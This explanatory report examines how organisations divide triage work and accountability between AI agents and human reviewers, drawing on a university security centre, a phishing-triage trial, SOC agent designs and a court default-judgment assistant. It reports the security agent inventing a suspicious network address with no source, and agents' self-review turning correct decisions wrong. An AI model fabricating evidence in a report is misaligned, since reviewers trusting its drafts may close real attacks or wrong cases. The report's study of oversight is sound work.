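# How work and responsibility are divided between AI agents and human reviewers in organisations

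## What is divided when an AI agent makes the first pass

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as searches and database queries. Organisations increasingly have agents make the first pass over a stream of cases, such as security alerts, court files, insurance claims or code changes, examining each one before any person does. Human reviewers then accept, change or reject what the agent has produced. The organisation using the agent (the deployer) and the company supplying it (the vendor) together decide which parts of the work the agent does. In doing so, they also determine, usually without discussing it, who will be able to notice a mistake.

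An AI agent works in a loop, which Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025) describe formally in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*. The model starts with a context containing the request and any background its designers supply. It then takes an action, which may be to reason further, call a tool or check its earlier steps. The output goes into the context, and the cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. An agent examining a suspicious login might query the login records, see that the employee connected from abroad, search for a travel booking and then write its conclusion. A compulsory human approval sits outside this loop and limits execution in a way the agent cannot bypass. Designers therefore decide when people step in, and so far they have mostly involved them early. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. According to the summary in *Dependable Long-Horizon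 LLM Agents* (2026), 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

### The steps of a case

Handling a case like the suspicious login takes five steps. First, someone or something has to gather the facts (the time, the place, the device, the employee's travel plans). The second step is to judge whether the login is harmless or hostile, and the third is to recommend closing the alert or locking the account. Acting on the recommendation is a separate, fourth step, since a recommendation can sit unread for a day. Finally, somebody has to answer for the result, for example if the employee was only on holiday and missed a deadline because the account was locked.

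An agent or a person can take any of the first four steps, in almost any combination. A person can gather the facts and ask the software for a verdict, which is how older scoring tools worked, or an agent can gather the facts and stop there. The fifth step is harder to divide. An agent can do some of the work of answering for a decision, such as logging its reasons or reopening and correcting a file, but it cannot lose its job or pay damages. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Luciana Rousseau of the recruitment company Morson Group says agents can occupy a role but cannot own its consequences.

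Most deployments follow one of three arrangements. In the first, the agent drafts and a person decides every case, as in the university security team described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). In the second, the agent does triage, which means sorting cases by how much human attention each should get, if any. It closes some cases itself and passes the rest to people. In the third, the agent acts on every case, and people check a sample afterwards.

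| Step | Agent drafts, a person decides every case | Agent closes some cases and passes on the rest | Agent acts, people check samples afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather facts | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Reach a verdict | Person, starting from the agent's draft | Agent for the closed cases, person for the others | Agent |
| Recommend an action | Agent proposes, person settles it | Agent for the closed cases, person for the others | Agent |
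| Act | Person, or agent after approval | Agent closes, person acts on the others | Agent |
| Answer for the result | Reviewer, and whoever designed the process | Whoever set the threshold, and the reviewer for the cases passed on | Whoever let the agent act and planned the sampling |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a different vocabulary, which many writers use. A person who must approve every decision is "in the loop". Someone who watches the system and steps in only when a case looks unusual is "on the loop", and someone who sets its goals and judges its overall results is "over the loop". These terms match the three arrangements closely but not exactly, because a person on the loop can in principle look at anything, while a reviewer who relies on an agent to pass on exceptions sees only those cases.

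One workflow can include all three. In ITPro's example of an agent that handles invoices, the agent settles small discrepancies within a tolerance agreed with the finance team and sends unusual cases to a person with the supporting records. A change to a supplier's bank details goes through a separate check outside the agent's control. Only the handling of small discrepancies is autonomous, in the sense that the agent acts without a person approving each case.

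### A worked example of triage

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications, of which 20 contain a serious error that would lead to a wrong payment. The agent reads all 1,000, closes 850 as sound and passes the other 150 to reviewers. Those 150 include 18 of the 20 errors. Reviewers recognise 90% of the errors that reach them, so they find about 16. The agent misses two errors at its threshold, the cut-off that decides which cases a person sees, and the reviewers miss about two more.

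The agent's first pass saves reviewers about 75 hours. They need 3 minutes a case, because the agent has attached the documents that led it to flag it, so 150 cases take 7.5 hours. Reading all 1,000 files from scratch at 5 minutes each would take 83 hours. If reviewers still caught 90% of errors, which is doubtful over 83 hours of mostly sound files, they would find 18, about two more than they find with the agent's first pass.

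The agent passes on 90% of the 20 errors and reviewers recognise 90% of those, so they find 16.2. Making either the agent or the reviewers perfect would raise the total to 18. The office can also move the agent's threshold. If a more cautious setting passed on 300 cases containing 19 of the errors, reviewers would find about 17, but their work would double to 15 hours, which is a lot of extra time for less than one more error.

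Responsibility for the losses depends on where they happened. The reviewers could not have caught the two errors in the closed pile, since nobody showed them those files. Responsibility for those errors lies with whoever set the threshold, which may be a manager at the office or, if the office kept the factory setting without testing it, partly the vendor. The other two errors were in files that a reviewer checked, so that reviewer is questioned first. But if the manager allowed only 3 minutes per file and the error would have taken ten to see, the manager is responsible. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware told ITPro that "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake", but added that an employee reviewing an exception is responsible for the decision they are really able to make.

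Errors missed at the threshold are also much harder to see than errors missed at review, because the closed files carry no reviewer's name and the errors go unnoticed until somebody complains. If the office drew 100 of the 850 closed files at random and read them in full, it would spend more than 8 hours, longer than the whole review of the 150, and would have only about a 22% chance of finding at least one of the two errors.

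*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, and models separately the errors that the AI misses and the flagged errors that people fail to correct. It compares a scheme in which people review only flagged cases with one in which ordinary review of unflagged cases also continues. When the simulation assumed that the AI detected fewer errors, 17 jurisdictions met their target under the first scheme and 25 under the second. When it assumed instead that people corrected flagged errors less often, the counts were 17 and 24. The combined scheme is more exposed to failures of human correction than to missed errors because ordinary review can still catch a case that the AI missed, whereas a flagged case that a person handled badly gets no second look. These results rest on modelling assumptions, such as four in five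 flags being real errors, but the same weakness would exist in any office that treats a reviewed case as finished.

A deployer also can't tell from an agent's accuracy how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. Presumably the second was better at picking out the cases that needed review.

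### Automation bias

The 90% in the example is an assumption, and a generous one for some kinds of work. Reviewers who start from a machine's conclusion tend to check it less than they should. This is called automation bias, and researchers first described it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between overlooking problems that the system did not flag and acting on its wrong advice. In the benefits office, the first form is built into the process because reviewers do not read 850 of the files. The second can occur in any of the 150 they do read, if the agent's note makes a real error sound trivial.

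The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that gives a measure of the second form. The trial gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included the critical evaluation of its output, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Examiners who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning at 84.9% with clean advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians chose to look at the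 advice.

The trial was small, the patients existed only on paper, and the advice was wrong half the time, which is worse than most deployers would tolerate. The high error rate probably does not make the result an overestimate, because users have less reason to stay alert when a system rarely errs. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and several described becoming less alert in this way. One examined the system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Some noticed only when something visibly went wrong, such as a citation to an article that did not exist.

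People can also give AI advice too little weight. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups discounted correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The benefits office would face the same problem. Of the 150 cases that its agent passes on, 132 are false alarms, so a reviewer who clears every case is right 88% of the time but misses all 18 errors.

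### Verification cost

Automation bias depends partly on a reviewer's temperament and training, and partly on verification cost, which is the time and effort needed to confirm an output without redoing the work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) divides the verification of scientific papers into tasks that also suit case files: finding the main claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering the unstated assumptions, and checking that the evidence actually supports the claim. If these tasks take nearly as much work as doing the case from scratch, the first pass has saved little, and a reviewer under pressure will skip some of them.

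The usual remedy is to attach evidence, meaning source material that a reviewer can use to check the agent's conclusion. The form of that evidence makes a great difference. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 online workers to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation written by an AI instructed to justify the answer.

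| What the reviewer had | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments that were correct | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

Workers with the AI explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, as the last column shows, although only about 70% deserved acceptance. Working back from these averages, they caught roughly 40% of the wrong answers, against about 74% for workers with the full article and 81% for those with the paragraphs. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and a manager who looked only at the first two columns would choose the AI explanation. As a rough comparison, a 40% catch rate at the benefits office would mean that reviewers worked faster than before but found only 8 of 20 errors.

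Irons and colleagues explain the gap with a distinction from older research on automation, which matches the division between the first two steps of a case. Software that gathers the facts generally helps the person who decides. Software that also proposes the decision brings new risks, because the person disengages and becomes worse at noticing errors. The paragraphs only gathered facts, while the explanation also proposed a decision. The finding has two limits. The participants were not professionals with a stake in the data, and the full article produced the best accuracy on answers that summarised or listed several things, since three paragraphs may leave out what matters.

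An AI's opinion can sometimes help a reviewer. In a second physician trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the system's general accuracy figure and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three models of different families. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other half. The result may differ from the animal study's because these models could contradict the recommendation, whereas the explanation in that study was required to defend it.

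Reviewers need effort to disagree with an answer as well as to check it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures from company reports against the original tables. Some had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to mark it wrong. Those who had to supply the right figure let more errors through but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The requirement would still be a bad choice for an office that cares mainly about missed errors.

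A better display does not necessarily solve the problem either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a new interface for checking the work of an agent that operates a web browser. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on the accuracy of their final judgments. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old interface. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent had approached the task reasonably.

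### Assignment, blame and liability

"The reviewer is responsible" can mean that checking the case is the reviewer's assigned task, that the reviewer is to blame for not doing something they could and should have done, or that the reviewer is liable, meaning legally required to pay damages or a penalty for harm. In ordinary work all three are often true of the same person, but this tends to change when an agent makes the first pass. The benefits office assigns all 150 cases to reviewers, but a reviewer who has 3 minutes to check a case is hardly to blame for missing a problem that takes 10 minutes to find. In most legal systems, a household that received too little money will sue the office, regardless of who reviewed the case.

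*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes a person who keeps formal responsibility for a judgment whose substance came largely from an AI system. In the extreme case, nominal review, the person signs without the time, information or authority to decide otherwise. Laws on insurance denials are meant to prevent this. Ye draws on Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human is blamed even if they had little control. Ye proposes naming in advance the decisions that a person must be able to explain, endorse, defend under challenge and correct. Ye also treats accountability as broader than blame. When the two lost applications come to light, someone has to reopen them, explain the error to the applicants and change the threshold, even if that person did nothing wrong.

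Three legal terms recur in disputes over such systems. Negligence is harming someone by failing to take the care that the law requires towards them. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller legally responsible for harm from a defective product, in many legal systems without proof that anyone was careless. Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that someone relies on, typically by signing a contract.

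The same two lost applications could lead to any of these claims. If the office set the threshold to suit its staffing and never tested the applications being closed, the claim is negligence. If the software skipped the second page of every scanned form, the applicants' lawyers may pursue the vendor for product liability, if local law counts software as a product. And if the vendor told the office that the agent caught every serious error, when the vendor's own tests showed that it caught nine in ten, the office may have a claim for misrepresentation, regardless of how well its reviewers handled the 150 files.

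## A security team that let an agent draft its alert reports

Kritan Banstola, Faayed Al Faisal and colleagues spent 14 months studying a large university's security operations centre, the team that monitors its networks and computers for break-ins. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes how two doctoral students took jobs there as entry-level analysts, worked regular shifts and built an agent to take over the most repetitive part of the job. During the last four months, their colleagues could use the agent to draft reports, though a person still decided every case. The agent's logs preserved each draft and the ticketing system preserved the report the analyst signed, so the researchers could compare the two and see which parts of the agent's work the analysts were willing to put their names to.

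### Triage by hand

Detection software raises an alert when activity on a network matches a rule for spotting attacks. Most alerts are harmless, because ordinary activity often matches the same rules. The study reproduces one alert about a device on the campus network that had contacted an address of four common words, the format that the internet company Cloudflare uses for its tunnels. A tunnel makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Students use tunnels for their own projects, and some attackers use them to control machines they have broken into. The alert included a request for the university to find out whether this traffic was legitimate.

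At this university, students did most of that job. The centre employed 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, each for 10 to 20 hours a week, alongside two full-time analysts and two managers. The students did tier-1 triage, which meant deciding whether to close an alert or pass it to a more senior analyst, and writing up their reasons in the ticket, the file that records the case.

Most of the work was finding out what the alert was about. An analyst looked up the outside address on a reputation service such as VirusTotal, which collects assessments from dozens of security products, then searched the central store of network logs for the internal address that had made the connection. Campus networks assign addresses to devices temporarily, so the analyst needed another tool to find out which device had held that address at that minute, and another to find its owner. Each system had its own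 login, query language and results format. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small fraction of the time deciding whether the intrusion was real. The researchers therefore designed the agent to gather the evidence and left the decision to the analysts.

### The agent's part

The agent makes the same lookups one after another, choosing each according to what the last one returned. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes how an early version handled a real alert. A computer on campus had contacted an outside address that a detection rule linked to a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access. The agent first retrieved the network logs for the two addresses. It then queried VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 security products flagged the outside domain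 as malicious, although none flagged the numerical address behind it. It found the internal address in a different log store, the device in the address records, and the owner in the staff and student directory. Its report concluded that the computer was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the outside domain.

The agent had read-only access. It used a fixed set of functions to retrieve tickets, run log queries and look up reputations, and could not close a ticket, disable an account or block an address. The researchers point out that a run that goes wrong therefore wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the centre's systems. However, an analyst who believes a wrong draft can still close the ticket for a real attack. The language model ran on a machine inside the centre, so names and internal addresses never left the university's network.

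An analyst who disagreed with a draft could add information, ask for more work or start again. Banstola and colleagues describe an alert for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The rule had matched the word "reverse", which is also the name of a database function. The agent relied on the match and on VirusTotal's verdicts, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the university's web server. One of the researchers, who was handling the ticket, told it to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the agent changed its conclusion to a likely false alarm.

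In the field study, managers chose which analysts could use the agent, and all the chosen analysts had worked at the centre for at least six months. The researchers briefed them on the agent's abilities, its limits and the data it could reach, and told them to treat its output as decision support, not as an authoritative judgment. Use was voluntary, and because the centre had not officially adopted the agent, analysts used it at their own risk and remained responsible for every ticket they closed. The researchers think this made analysts more careful, and say that official approval might change how much they trust the agent. Every analyst heard the same briefing, so the study can't show how much difference it made.

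### Screenshots as evidence

In the first four weeks, the analysts barely used the agent, and it handled 1.4% of the centre's tickets. Its early drafts gave the results of each lookup as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. They told the researchers that they always attached screenshots of the source pages to their own reports. On 28 May 2026 the researchers changed the agent so that whenever it looked something up, an automated browser also opened the corresponding page, took a screenshot and attached it to the draft. In the last four weeks of the tracking period, the agent handled 47.9% of tickets, peaking at 65.4% in the final week.

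*It is Not Yet Another Tool* attributes the change to how easily analysts could verify each claim. A language model can write that VirusTotal flagged an address whether or not it did, and the analyst can't tell the difference without running the query. This model could produce only text, so it could not have made the screenshots, which came from the software that ran the lookups. They showed the page the analyst would have opened anyway, so the analyst could check each lookup at a glance.

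The figures can't show how much of the rise the screenshots caused. Analysts had brought the agent only three tickets before the change, so there is almost nothing to compare the later tickets with. The researchers also rewrote the agent's default instructions on 17 July, and by the calendar the last four weeks began within days of that. By then the analysts had been getting used to the agent for months, and weekly use varied with the shifts of the few people who used it. The researchers saw the largest shift in attitude just after the screenshots arrived, but they built the agent and had a stake in its success.

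The analysts may also have changed their minds simply because the new version saved them work. Reports at this centre needed screenshots, so an analyst who accepted a text-only draft still had to visit every page to collect them. The new version collected them too, and an analyst might have welcomed that without trusting the agent any more than before. The two explanations predict much the same behaviour, so a count of reused screenshots can't separate them. Analysts kept all the agent's screenshots on 78 of the 105 tickets after the change and some of them on another 17, but pasting an image into a report does not prove that anyone looked at it closely. On 51 of the study's 108 tickets, analysts added at least one image of their own, which means that somebody still opened a source themselves or had another picture to hand.

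A screenshot is also limited because it proves only what was on a page, and the analyst still has to judge whether the page is relevant to the case. The agent's one clear error of judgment in the study was about relevance. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a user's internet address. Some password-stealing programs use the same service, so a rule had fired, and the alert included a link to a VirusTotal page about one such program as background reading. The agent looked that program up and wrote its report as though the program were on the computer, even though the draft also noted that the logs showed no sign of it there. A screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have been genuine, but it would not have been evidence that the program was on the computer.

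### Content, verdict and recommendation

The researchers examined 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026, 100 of which were handled by three of the six analysts. They measured how much of each draft survived by comparing its words with those of the final report, ignoring their order. Even a report that an analyst wrote from scratch scored about 50%, because it named the same addresses and devices as the draft. The median score was 96.7%, but the scores clustered at the two ends, with 59 tickets at 95% or more and 28 below 75%. Analysts seem to have decided quickly whether a draft was usable, and they seldom kept the good parts of a bad one.

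A high score shows that an analyst kept the agent's words, but analysts often kept the words and rejected the judgment. The researchers therefore counted three kinds of acceptance separately:

- Analysts kept the content, in whole or in part, on 98 tickets (91%).
- They agreed with the verdict, which could be benign, uncertain or malicious, on 72 (67%).
- They kept the recommendation on 74 (69%).

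On the other 34 tickets, analysts deleted the proposed action, such as isolating a device or blocking an address, and recommended doing nothing. They still reused nearly as much of these drafts as of the others, with a median of 94.2% against 97.2%. Typically an analyst filed the whole investigation and cut only the closing sentences. In at least two cases the analyst was not disagreeing with the agent, because somebody had already disabled the account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

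Other security staff divide the work in much the same way. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 practitioners. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as analysing an incident.

The table shows how the agent's verdicts compare with those that analysts filed. Some of the cells follow from the study's other counts.

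| Agent's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts agreed with all 38 benign verdicts. Because a benign verdict recommends no action, those tickets also count as agreement on the recommendation. On the other 70 tickets, analysts agreed with the verdict on 34 and kept the recommendation on 36, about half in each case. The overall rates of 67% and 69% therefore overstate how often analysts agreed with the agent when it raised a concern.

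Most of the disagreement came from the 40 uncertain verdicts, of which analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of the 26 concerned Cloudflare tunnels. Each of these alerts looked odd on its own, and the agent could not look up anything that would settle it. The analysts knew that students on this network ran their own devices and often set up tunnels. The researchers conclude that the agent's reasoning was sound but that it lacked the local base rate, meaning how often such traffic is harmless on this network. I would add that a base rate settles most cases correctly but doesn't help an analyst identify the exceptions, so a tunnel could be a good way for an attacker to go unnoticed on this network.

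On those 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the agent's doubts before filing, so later readers see a benign verdict with supporting evidence and no sign that the agent's draft was inconclusive. The original drafts are in the agent's logs, but only the researchers could read them. Keeping the logs from managers protected the analysts who took part in the study. A centre that adopted such an agent permanently would have to choose between that protection and a record of which analysts overruled the agent on which tickets.

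On seven tickets, the agent called the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. One was the mix-up over the password-stealing program. In five of the other six, the disagreement was over how much weight to give a clean reputation when a rule had matched a known attack. In four of those, the firewall had already dropped the incoming traffic. The agent was judging what the sender was probably trying to do, and the analyst was judging whether the university still had a problem, so both verdicts could be reasonable.

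The logs also contain one fabrication. An alert reported traffic that matched the pattern of tunnel addresses, and the agent's draft named a specific address of that form as suspicious. The address appeared neither in the alert nor in anything the agent had looked up. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where it had come from. This was the only time in the 108 tickets that an analyst asked the agent to explain its method or source, and analysts sent follow-up messages on just 17 tickets, so the incident gives limited support to the researchers' view that analysts stayed alert. It is more reassuring that the researchers compared drafts with the agent's own records and found no other invented evidence.

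### Analysts who wrote their own instructions

Analysts could rewrite the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that set what order it looked things up in, when it abandoned a line of inquiry and how it laid out the report. Analysts kept a median of 98.2% of the draft on the 55 tickets where the agent ran under an analyst's own prompt, compared with 69.8% on the 38 that used the default. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* concludes that analysts trust the agent more when they can shape it.

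The report's format may account for much of the gap. When the researchers rewrote the default prompt in July, they changed only the format, not the investigation, and the 15 tickets that used the new version had a median of 94.2%. Nobody assigned prompts at random, and the analysts who wrote their own were probably also the keenest users. Personal prompts also have a possible drawback. If an analyst habitually skips a check and writes that habit into the instructions, the agent will skip it too, and the draft will match what the analyst expected to read.

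*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from a multinational company, where two researchers worked with the security team for six months. One of their tools helped analysts write log queries. The first version drew mostly on examples from the security vendor's website, and it filled in generic or invented values because analysts had no convenient way to give it the details of an alert. Analysts complained that it disrupted their work. The researchers added a separate box for log data, the centre's director told analysts to contribute examples from their own cases, and use increased. The study gives few figures and, because it shares an author with the university study, does not independently confirm it. Management also limited what an agent could do on its own. The company's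 AI governance team had not approved automatic access to certain internal systems, so analysts who used another of the tools had to supply the data by hand.

### Time saved

The three main users of the university's agent closed their tickets in a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes. Nobody had timed their work before they used the agent, so the only baseline is their estimates from memory. The first estimated 10 to 20 minutes for a ticket by hand, and the second about 15. The third estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so 20.6 minutes is an improvement only if most of the tickets were complex. The measured times also include interruptions, so they overstate the time spent working on each ticket. All three analysts said the agent saved them time, and the researchers put the saving at 30 to 50%.

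Banstola and colleagues had earlier run a small timed comparison. The two researchers, who had also built the agent, handled eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. The agent was faster on seven, and they report an average saving of about 40%. Nearly all of the saving came from the four tickets they handled by hand first, where the agent cut the total time by 56%. On the four where they used the agent first, it cut the total by 4%. Whoever handles a ticket a second time already knows the answer. Counting only first attempts, the average was about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent. That saving is similar to the one reported, but it comes from comparing two different sets of four tickets.

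One analyst said the saved time went into examining tickets in more depth. By the last two weeks, the same analyst was also saying "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent).

### Attacks that an agent calls harmless

None of these figures shows whether the tickets ended with the right answer. Analysts read the agent's draft before deciding, so their agreement is not an independent check, and the researchers did not have anyone rework the tickets separately. Analysts also chose which alerts to bring to the agent, and they may have avoided the ones they expected it to get wrong. The most worrying gap concerns the 38 benign verdicts, all of which analysts accepted. They may all have been correct, but if one was wrong, an analyst approved a report that called an attack benign.

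Microsoft has tested how well analysts catch that kind of mistake. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of the company's own agent for sorting phishing emails. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and could inspect their text, links and attachments. The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each analyst's queue, making it appear that the agent had flagged one harmless email and cleared one malicious one.

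One group saw the agent's verdicts and a short explanation of each. Bono told them in advance that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A control group worked without any mention of AI. The table shows how often each group's decisions matched the agent's verdicts.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
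| Correctly flagged as malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Wrongly flagged as malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the top two rows are not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's accusations. The agent's clearances had a much stronger effect. They helped analysts stop treating harmless emails as attacks, but made them almost three times as likely to miss a real attack. It is reasonable to rely on a verdict that is right 95% of the time. The trial can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the accuracy figures, since the same people received both.

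Bono concludes that if analysts mostly agree with the agent's clearances, there is little point in showing them the cleared emails. Microsoft's product closes those emails automatically, and analysts read only the ones the agent has flagged. Under that scheme, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, or 3.1 times as many if malicious emails were more common and the agent made errors at the planted rate. Not having to read the cleared emails accounted for about 83% of the gain.

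The trial's figures show how many more attacks a team would miss by making that choice. If 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80, analysts who read only the flagged emails will recognise 88% of those, or about 70. If they also read the cleared emails, they will catch 54% of the 20 that the agent missed, bringing the total to about 81. They would have to read all the cleared emails to find those 11 extra attacks, and cleared emails make up 20 of every 25 in a queue like the trial's. A team with a long backlog may reasonably decline, and the number of extra attacks missed falls as the agent improves. But whoever turned on automatic closing then answers for the attacks in the closed pile, as with the benefits office's threshold.

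The number of attacks an agent clears by mistake depends partly on how it investigates. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity, with a staged attack in it, and gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. They tested five common agent designs, including the loop of reasoning and lookups that the university's agent uses. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

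Many of the misses followed a search that returned nothing. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong logs or the wrong hour. Four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches for surrounding activity came back empty. The university's screenshots helped with this problem in a way the reuse figures don't measure. One analyst in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* looked at a screenshot of an empty results page and told the agent it had found nothing because it had searched only one type of log. The analyst could see that only because the screenshot showed the search as well as its result.

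Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. When the agent reviewed and revised its decisions, it corrected 16 wrong answers but changed 79 right ones to wrong. When it wrote and answered its own checking questions, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Tsegai and colleagues found that these reviews often reinterpreted the evidence the agent already had instead of looking for more. They then built a system that divides the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, and a third, which does not share the first one's reasoning, challenges the proposal. The fourth rules on the dispute, requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on, and can order another round of searches.

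This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people, against 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. The researchers had built it to fix failures they had seen on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules, so it may do worse on other alerts. It raised roughly 12 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts. A large security centre can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all harmless. At the same rate, every 10,000 harmless alerts would leave analysts with more than 100 false alarms to read.

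## An assistant that checks debt judgments for court reviewers

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to check debt cases for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. They ran a randomised experiment to see whether it helped people find errors in the cases. They had an answer key, which the university's researchers lacked for their security tickets.

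### Judgments against people who do not respond

When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment, which is a ruling in its favour. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2014), which advises California's legislature, noted that defendants often don't know whether or how to respond, particularly if they never learned that their lender had sold the debt. Many of the companies that sue are debt buyers. According to the Center for Responsible Lending (2020), they buy debts at a deep discount, often without the paperwork, and frequently win judgments against people who don't owe the money.

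California law requires a debt buyer to produce business records and a sworn declaration before it can obtain a default judgment, according to the Debt Collection Lab's *More Paper in California*. The Lab also warns that people with no personal knowledge of a case may sign these declarations, and that a judgment can lead to wage deductions, seizure of money in a bank account or a claim on a home.

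No defendant is present to object, so the court's own staff have to find any problems. Staff at the Los Angeles court receive up to 30,000 of these requests a year. The court's research attorneys, the lawyers who assist judges, have about four minutes to check each file against more than a dozen legal requirements. A file from a debt buyer averages 55 pages.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt-buyer requests that the court had granted. Three trained law students checked each file independently, taking about 14 minutes each, and the majority answer counted as correct. Of these cases, 4% had defects that should have barred judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% needed amendment before judgment. If the 4% held across 30,000 requests a year, the court would be granting about 1,200 judgments that it should refuse.

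The researchers had chosen 92 of these cases from all requests, regardless of outcome. The court had granted every one, including six that it should have refused. A defendant who never appeared is also unlikely to point out the mistake, so these errors are as well hidden as those in the benefits office's closed files.

### Quotation first, recommendation afterwards

The software, called the Default Assistant, checks seven requirements and divides most of them into smaller questions. For the time limit on suing, it asks whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, whether a sworn declaration supports that date, and whether the buyer sued within four years of it. It works through each question in the same order:

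1. Text-recognition software converts the scanned file into text, page by page.
2. A search retrieves the 4 or 10 pages most relevant to the question.
3. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables needed to answer it.
4. An ordinary matching program looks for each passage in the original file. It replaces the model's version with an exact copy and discards any passage it can't find.
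5. The model receives the surviving passages and writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

The reviewer sees the quotations under the explanation and can open their source pages, usually with the passage highlighted. The researchers wrote the searches in advance, so the assistant has less freedom than the university's security agent, which chose each lookup itself.

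*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) proposed selecting the supporting passages before writing the text. Other systems write an answer and its citations together, or write the answer first and look for support later. Compared with a system that cited whole documents, the method cut the time people needed to check a sentence against its citations from 47 seconds to 22 for summaries, and from 59 to 35 for answers to questions. Its citations fully supported more of the sentences in answers (94.4% against 87.6%) but fewer of those in summaries (79.9% against 89.3%). The model sometimes added a detail from just outside the passage it had selected.

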